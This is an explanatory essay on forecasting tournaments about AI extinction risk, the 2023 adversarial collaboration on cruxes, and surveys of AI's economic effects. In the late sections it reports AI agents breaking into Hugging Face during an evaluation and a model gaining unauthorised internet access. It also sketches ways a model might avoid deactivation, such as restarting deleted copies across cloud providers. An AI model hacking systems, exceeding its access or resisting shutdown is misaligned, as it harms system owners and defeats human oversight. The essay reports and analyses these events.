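The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their long-term estimates. The two could still be related, because only 38 questions had resolved and they covered topics as different as bioweapons and solar power. Someone could understand AI very well and still forecast hydrogen poorly. But the superforecasters' records in this tournament were no better, which removes one common reason for preferring their extinction estimates.

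### Later forecasts of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, worked with two other organisations to score 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers, and they were far more worried than the superforecasters. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

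The forecasters' median prediction was very accurate on some tests. They expected AI systems to solve 40% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when it was 82%, and slightly overestimated the result on a programming test. They also expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual figure. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

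The errors grew in the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, 32% by the end of 2026, was higher than most people's, but AI systems had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

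Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the selection may exaggerate the pattern. But Todd also reports being wrong in the same direction, and the errors in the mathematics forecasts are large enough to leave little doubt that the pattern is real. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on growth and employment by this point.

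### Why argument changed so few minds

One explanation is that the participants never properly engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had not met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Participants' comments partly support this. One spent about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another said superforecasters and experts began talking to each other only after months of work, when enthusiasm had faded. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

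Low engagement probably made participants less persuasive, but it does not seem to be the main reason views changed so little, since the most active participants hardly changed theirs either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up in which 22 people focused only on AI for eight weeks and still converged very little.

The choice of experts may explain much of the original gap. The institute looked for them in university departments and research laboratories, and through organisations that work on existential risk. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a grave danger. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with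 9% of the superforecasters. AI researchers who thought the subject silly would also have been unlikely to work on it for several months. A more typical group of AI researchers might therefore have given lower estimates.

The superforecasters were also an unusual group. They had earned their title on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change usually makes a forecast more accurate. That habit may have made them too slow to accept that an unprecedented event could happen within 80 years. The way the two groups were selected can explain why they started so far apart, but it is less useful for explaining why neither persuaded the other.

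Karger and colleagues (2025) blame the weak incentives that come with questions about the distant future. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them. As evidence, they note that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. However, someone who reasoned carefully from a consistent theory would do the same if the theory said that AI becomes dangerous only once it is more capable than people. The explanation also applies equally to the superforecasters, because someone who forecasts 0.38% will not be embarrassed or vindicated any sooner than someone who forecasts 3%.

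The remaining explanation is that the two groups trusted different kinds of evidence. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which would be surprising if they disagreed only about AI. The specialists' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which is nearly the same ratio as for AI. Karger suggested in the interview that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who starts from the long record of human survival will find all these dangers less likely than someone who starts from how each disaster could unfold. Rosenberg and colleagues found a related difference in the follow-up, where sceptics doubted the value of theoretical arguments with many steps.

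This explanation fits the lack of persuasion better than the others, because people cannot be persuaded by a kind of argument to which they give almost no weight. But it is harder to separate from selection, since the same recruitment could have produced an expert group unusually fond of theory. Participants were not asked how much weight they gave to base rates or to theory, so the tournament's data cannot settle the matter.

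### From underestimating AI to underestimating extinction

Since the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, their estimate of extinction risk might seem too low for the same reason. Some answers to a survey after the tournament show how well this reasoning holds. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. The table gives the median answers of the 78 superforecasters and the 21 to 23 AI experts who replied.

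| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate for 2100 would rise to about 1%. That is more than four times their original figure, but still only half of what the experts said before making any assumption. The experts' estimate would rise as well, so most of the gap would remain. By this measure, disagreement about the speed of AI accounts for only a small part of the dispute over 2100. The two groups are much closer for 2200, which suggests that many superforecasters expected the danger to develop slowly after AGI arrived. (The last two questions did not specify the cause of extinction, so they are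 not exactly comparable with the first.)

The 1% may understate how far the superforecasters should move now, because it covers AGI arriving at any time by 2070. Arrival in 2030 would leave less time to prepare than arrival in 2069, and more years for something to go wrong before 2100. Nobody asked the superforecasters about AGI by 2030 specifically.

A forecast of extinction also depends on claims that benchmark scores do not test. Some superforecasters thought that AI could not reach people in remote places, or that governments would regulate it in time. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics disproves neither claim, though faster progress is indirect evidence against the second because it gives governments less time.

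The record could still count against the superforecasters more generally if the habit of mind that made them underestimate AI also made them dismiss the risk. The details of their errors give this only limited support. Epoch AI found that some people who underestimated the cybersecurity results had failed to continue the existing trend. Todd had averaged a recent, faster trend with an older, slower one, and the faster one continued. Both forecasts could have been improved with ordinary data, without any theory about advanced AI's goals. The record therefore supports extrapolating from trends at least as much as trusting theoretical arguments, but forecasters have no trend in human extinctions to extrapolate.

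More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but many will not help decide between the two groups. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters often gave similar short-term forecasts while disagreeing strongly about existential risk, so those outcomes will surprise both groups or neither. One exception is the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but the superforecasters could still keep their 1% forecast for extinction.

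## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe

The 2022 tournament showed that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about extinction, but it did not show what might bring their views closer. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out. It used adversarial collaboration, a method for disputes in which each side keeps citing its own studies.

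In an adversarial collaboration, opponents first work out exactly where they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter. They then jointly gather that evidence and publish the results, whoever turns out to be right. The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman was the method's best-known champion. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he had lost patience with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them.

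Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the research was better for it. Few had abandoned their original theory, and one said that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider." The survey may make the method look better than it is, because it included nobody whose collaboration had collapsed before producing results.

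No experiment can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would have answers by 2030, and to forecast how each answer would change their estimate of that risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the project, recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

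This selection gave each side capable advocates but left out people with views in between. It also makes opinion hard to separate from background, because most of the sceptics were generalists and all of the concerned participants were specialists. The results describe two selected groups and cannot show what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe.

The project ran through April and May. Participants argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

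The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

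The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts for substantive reasons, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs.

Their opponents' arguments explain only some of these changes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. Of the six concerned participants who changed their estimates, three said they now expected a better response from governments or society. A fourth had learned that the arrival of modern humans was less deadly for other human species than the participant had thought. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take control but people would survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

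One sceptic raised their forecast tenfold, though only to 0.00001%, after noticing an inconsistency. They had told an opponent that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. A forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects on average, so theirs had been too low.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups stayed so far apart. One of them, poor understanding of the other side's case, is unlikely. When participants listed the best arguments on each side at the end of the project, their accounts of their opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. One exception was that sceptics often named precaution against an unlikely disaster as one of the best arguments for concern, but the concerned participants seldom used it, presumably because they did not think the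 disaster unlikely. Listing arguments is a fairly easy test, however, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed article on the project, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Measuring what an answer would change

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this explanation, the organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it did. From those answers, the organisers calculated the probability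 of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

They then scored the cruxes in two ways. The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event in the crux and U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, then

value of information = P(C) × K[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U if not C), P(U)]

K[p, q] = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

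K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Here it measures how much more accurate someone who now believes p would expect to be if they said p instead of q. Because it uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than its size in percentage points would suggest.

In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, someone puts catastrophe at 20% and gives a crux a 35% chance of happening. If the crux happens, their estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. K is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The crux provides about 2% of that maximum, which was a good score in this project.

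A crux is not informative for someone whose estimate would be the same however it resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the project's data and code, includes the example of a sceptic called Eve (all names are aliases). Eve put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not AI became central to the most expensive cyberattacks.

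Six questions had no informational value for the median participant in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030, and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 date was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to at least 5%. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say that their estimates had halved.

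Each group had 11 people, so many of these rankings could be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated random samples from each group and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise, though their top question usually stayed near the top.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. It starts from a measure of their disagreement. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, then

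D[a, b] = K[a, b] + K[b, a]

This equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. Then

value of discrimination = D now − (w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C)

Here w is the geometric pool of the two people's probabilities for C, with equal weights. A positive result means the crux is convergent and should narrow the gap on average, while a negative result means it is divergent.

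### The evaluator crux

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

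In an example of the calculation, Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%.

| | Flint's risk of catastrophe | Riley's risk of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.10% | 30% | 28.9 | 0.458 |
| If METR reports the abilities | 1.30% | 35% | 33.7 | 0.543 |
| If it does not | 1.10% | 23.89% | 22.8 | 0.331 |

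Flint's odds on the finding are 1 to 99 and Riley's are 55 to 45. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 9, so w is exactly 10%. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.1 × 0.543 + 0.9 × 0.331, or 0.352. The value of discrimination is therefore 0.106, which is 23% of the original disagreement.

A positive finding would push these two further apart, because Riley would become more worried and Flint would hardly move. The formula predicts convergence only because it gives a negative answer nine times the probability of a positive one. If w is replaced with Riley's own probability of 55%, the expected reduction is only 2%, compared with 27% using Flint's 1%. So Flint would expect a good part of the disagreement to be resolved in Flint's favour over the years, while Riley would expect almost no progress.

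For most pairs the effect was smaller. There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking for this crux was Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They started 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement, and they convert this into an expected gap of about 21.5 points. (Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.)

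The improvement was so small partly because a consistent forecaster's possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current estimate. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if it came and 19.4% if it did not. The weighted average is 22.9%, Yael's starting estimate. If Blake had also given the finding a 31.5% chance, the expected gap could not have fallen below 22.7 points, however large the possible changes. Two people can expect a narrower gap in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. Blake gave it a 15% chance, which brought w down to 22%, so the expected gap shrank by about a point.

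In an ideal crux, two people disagree about what will happen but would draw the same conclusion from the outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. The other puts the chance of each at 1%, but would also put catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrived. By the formula, learning whether AGI arrives would remove about 40% of their disagreement on average. None of the real cruxes came close to this for the median pair.

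Very low estimates also limit how much any crux can be expected to change them. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%. The events on the list would also be settled by 2030, while the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100. The 5% is therefore weak evidence that the participants were stubborn, but it does show that most of their disagreement did not concern the near-term events on the list.

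Even so, the evaluator crux was the most convergent of the 2030 questions for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the longer version. Nearly all the sceptics agreed that the finding would be bad news. The concerned participants were divided, because it would mean that dangerous AI was closer but also that evaluators were good enough to catch it in time. One sceptic doubted that it would mean much, because a model might only just pass the tests and people would respond by strengthening safeguards.

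The most divergent crux was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. Riley gave this a 20% chance. If it happened, Riley's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 15%, and if it did not, the estimate would rise to about 34%. Claire, the sceptic in the median pair, would have stayed at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, they could expect to end up further apart.

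### Near agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues' third explanation, different expectations for the more distant future, accounts for much more of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

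The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need capable robots to gain power in the physical world, and that companies and governments would be slow to adopt it. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through people or computer networks without robots.

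A survey near the end of the project asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and the median person rating their life below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Outcome and period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider set, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
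| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

These are separate medians, so the figures for the three periods need not add up to the total. The groups differ by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe, 4.6 on the wider set by 2100, and 1.3 over a thousand years. Adding milder outcomes therefore narrows the gap more than extending the period does.

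The groups' estimates of 30% and 40% are close, but they cover some very different expectations. Judging by the medians for the individual outcomes, about six-sevenths of the sceptics' 7.6% by 2100 comes from worlds in which most people survive but live badly, while the concerned participants put most of their probability on extinction or mass death. As with the two experts in the pooling example who both gave 0.9%, similar totals can hide disagreement about what would happen. The survey did not break down the later centuries this way, so it does not show whether the groups imagined similar disasters after 2100.

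Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". A government that asked the two camps only whether to act might have found that they agreed more about that than about the probability of catastrophe.

### Theory, demonstrations and extraordinary claims

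Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth hypothesis is that the groups have different worldviews, including different ideas about which evidence to trust. This could explain why their expectations about the coming centuries differ. The researchers did not design the project to measure worldviews, so they rely mainly on participants' comments and the pattern of the cruxes.

Both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans reached their continents. Each side could therefore treat its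 own view as the default and ask the other to prove its case.

The choice of default also affected how participants built their estimates. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while people in Teshi's own camp listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If a sceptic thinks of four steps to catastrophe and gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 0.16%. If a concerned participant thinks of three conditions for survival and gives each a 93% chance, the probability of survival is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe. Neither needs an extreme opinion about any single step to get close to their group's median.

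Both calculations are incomplete in ways that favour the view of the person making them. The sceptic leaves out other routes to disaster, and the concerned participant leaves out other ways to survive. It would help if each person made both calculations and explained why the results do not add up to 100%.

The groups also disagreed about how much an argument could establish without a test. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Another sceptic, Gus, had concluded at university that thought experiments deserved little trust. Several concerned participants replied that base rates were a poor guide to something so unusual. Wesley added that nobody should begin with extreme confidence, because different classes of past events suggested different starting points. Wesley's point is a good objection to an estimate of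 0.0001%, but it does not show that 20% is right.

Members of both groups knew that their preferred kind of reasoning could fail. The concerned participants accepted that many convincing predictions about technology had been wrong, and the sceptics accepted that no class of past events was a perfect match. They also sometimes used each other's methods. The comparison with extinct mammals is an argument from past cases, and the concerned participant who lowered their estimate after re-examining extinct human species was correcting a base rate, so the dispute was partly about which past cases were relevant.

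Two cruxes show the difference in standards particularly well. One was whether theorists would find a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance of this by 2030. Such a solution would reduce the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%. The other was the evaluator crux, where a positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% but leave the median concerned participant's at 25%.

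These answers fit the idea that sceptics respond to demonstrations and concerned participants to theory, but other explanations are possible. The concerned team would have chosen the judges of the theoretical solution, so sceptics may have distrusted the judges more than the theory. A sceptic who expects ordinary safeguards to work may also see little need for a theoretical solution. Sceptics also did not find every demonstration persuasive. Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the sub-goals that instrumental convergence predicts would have been worth nothing to the median sceptic. Gus had already reviewed a paper claiming one such example and expected to see more. Sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous abilities in realistic conditions.

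The tenfold increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the finding, the same ratio that Ana gave the theoretical argument in the earlier example. But the finding would raise the median sceptic's probability only to 1%, and reaching 20% from there would require a further ratio of about 25. So most of the disagreement would remain even if METR produced the kind of evidence that sceptics asked for. The groups must also differ in their priors, or in what they think a dangerous AI could do.

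The two groups' distrust of each other's experts added to the problem. Nine sceptics considered what it would mean if the alignment researchers became less worried, and seven of them would not have changed their own estimates at all. Gus said that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would not by itself be a reason to follow them. Concerned participants gave somewhat more weight to superforecasters, but still far less than to their own experts. A crux that relies on one side's experts is therefore unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement.

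The project showed the disagreement about evidence far more clearly than the tournament had, and more clearly than any pooled estimate from 20% and 0.12% could. The disagreement remained because neither side gave the other a reason to trust a different kind of evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know where the difference comes from, but they suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

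### The cruxes in December 2026

All but one of the 37 forecasting questions concern events by 2030 or opinions in that year. Most can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but "no" only at the deadline, so the early results will mostly be "yes".

One crux was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. It was in effect resolved in November 2026, when AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Formally, a panel from Open Philanthropy would still have to confirm that prompts to an AI system had produced the key pieces of the proof.

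The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so here the sceptics were less surprised by AI's progress. But neither group had expected it to change the risk of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk was 20% if this happened and about 24% if it did not, and the sceptics' median estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%.

Whether another crux has resolved depends on the meaning of "disable". The crux was whether developers would try to "disable or destroy" an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which could include hacking on its own initiative. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that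 about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The crux has arguably resolved if a temporary pause counts as disabling a system, but not if the system must stay switched off.

The evaluator crux remains open. The July attack showed that agents could coordinate and gain access to computers they were not supposed to use, but the crux also requires evaluators to conclude that models can copy themselves and avoid deactivation. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because the models' capabilities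 were limited. That judgment is hard to reconcile with a finding that the models could already copy themselves and avoid deactivation.

The wording doesn't specify how a model would avoid deactivation, which could cause trouble if such a finding comes. The model might rent space from several cloud providers and restart any copy that someone deletes, or it might have to break into secured data centres and run there undetected, which is much harder. Sceptics who had the harder version in mind when they said 1% might not change their estimates for the easier one.

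No one seems to have surveyed the 22 participants again, so it is unclear whether their estimates have changed as they predicted. Some results from the project cast doubt on those predictions. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of the response from governments and society. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. One crux described two AI disasters, the second about ten times as large as the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate.

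## Economists and AI experts on growth and jobs

In the 2023 collaboration, the typical participant on each side thought that a few years of fast economic growth would not help them estimate the risk of catastrophe. People also disagree about growth itself, and some leaders of AI companies expect rates several times higher than most economists do. This dispute is easier to study than the one about extinction because governments publish growth figures every quarter.

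Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the economic effects of AI. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They first forecast the American economy taking everything into account, then forecast it under three scenarios of AI progress and estimated the probability of each scenario.

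The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

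### One median, several futures

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years leading up to the date. The last column shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid | 2050, rapid: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
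| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

The four groups' forecasts are similar in the first column but differ more if AI progresses rapidly. In that case, a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% or more by 2050, which would double the economy about every seven years. At the median economist's forecast of 3.5%, doubling would take 20 years.

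The overall forecasts agree so closely partly because respondents gave medians, which an unlikely scenario hardly affects. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 14% chance and otherwise expects growth of 2.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. Their overall median will be about 2.6% whether they expect 10% or 30% growth under rapid progress. Their mean would be 3.4% in the first case and 6.2% in the second. Karger and colleagues then took the median of each group's forecasts, so a minority with extreme expectations also had little influence on the group result.

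For 2050, the median economist and the median AI expert differ by 0.5 points overall, and by 0.6 points if AI progress is slow, 1.2 if it is moderate and 1.8 if it is rapid. (The medians are calculated separately for each scenario, so the gaps need not average to 0.5.) The speed of AI progress therefore looks like a divergent crux, because the two groups are further apart in every scenario than they are overall.

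The respondents' written reasons help explain the gap. According to Karger and colleagues, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. They also expected an ageing population and trade wars to slow growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. One side reasons mostly from past technologies and the other from what a new one could do, much as the sceptics and the concerned participants did in 2023.

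### Agreement and disagreement about jobs

Economists expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 58.3% in 2050. Their median forecast for 2050 is 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute this difference of 4.2 percentage points to AI. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is 11 million workers, which they round to 10 million. They warn that the comparison does not cleanly identify a causal effect, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

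The other groups' medians for the rapid scenario are similar, at 54.0% for AI experts, 54.6% for superforecasters and 57.7% for the public. Individual answers again vary widely. The middle half of the economists' answers runs from 50% to 60%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 36% to 60%. A quarter of the superforecasters therefore expect 36% or less of adults to be working or looking for work in this scenario.

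Economists put unemployment in 2050 at 6% even under rapid progress, compared with the AI experts' 8%. This is compatible with a large loss of jobs, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Anthropic's "extreme" scenario has higher unemployment, at 12% overall and 18% among people who do mental work, alongside growth of 15.4% a year. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) objects that most economic studies of AI cover only how much more people could produce. Growth also depends on whether the new products meet people's needs, and few studies examine what those products will be.

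The public's overall forecasts were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. In the 2023 project, by contrast, some people who gave very different probabilities thought the same response was warranted.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether people's forecasts differ because they expect different progress in AI or different effects from the same progress. They combined the respondents' whole distributions with a linear pool, which preserves disagreement, and split the variance of the result into four parts. Respondents had given full ranges only for their overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios and inferred the distribution for the merged one.

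They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

If we choose a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for the scenario, rapid progress will come up 25% of the time. Four-fifths of those draws will come from A, who gives rapid progress the higher probability, so mean growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0, or 7.6%. In the other scenario, two-fifths of the draws come from A, and mean growth is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4, or 2.24%. Mean growth is therefore 5.36 percentage points higher under rapid progress.

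Part of the variance lies within the scenarios. It consists of each forecaster's own uncertainty and the difference between the two forecasters' means:

uncertainty about growth at a given pace = 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47

disagreement about growth at a given pace = 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19

The rest lies between the scenarios. It arises because nobody knows which scenario will happen and because the forecasters give them different probabilities:

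uncertainty about the pace = ½ × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 5.36² = 4.74

disagreement about the pace = 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

The 0.15 is the distance between each forecaster's probability of rapid progress and their average of 0.25. The four parts add up to 6.05. The next table shows each as a share of the total, alongside the real results for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Technical name | Two-forecaster example | Economists |
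|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth at a given pace | Within scenario, within forecaster | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | Within scenario, between forecasters | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about the pace | Between scenarios, within forecaster | 78% | 4.9% |
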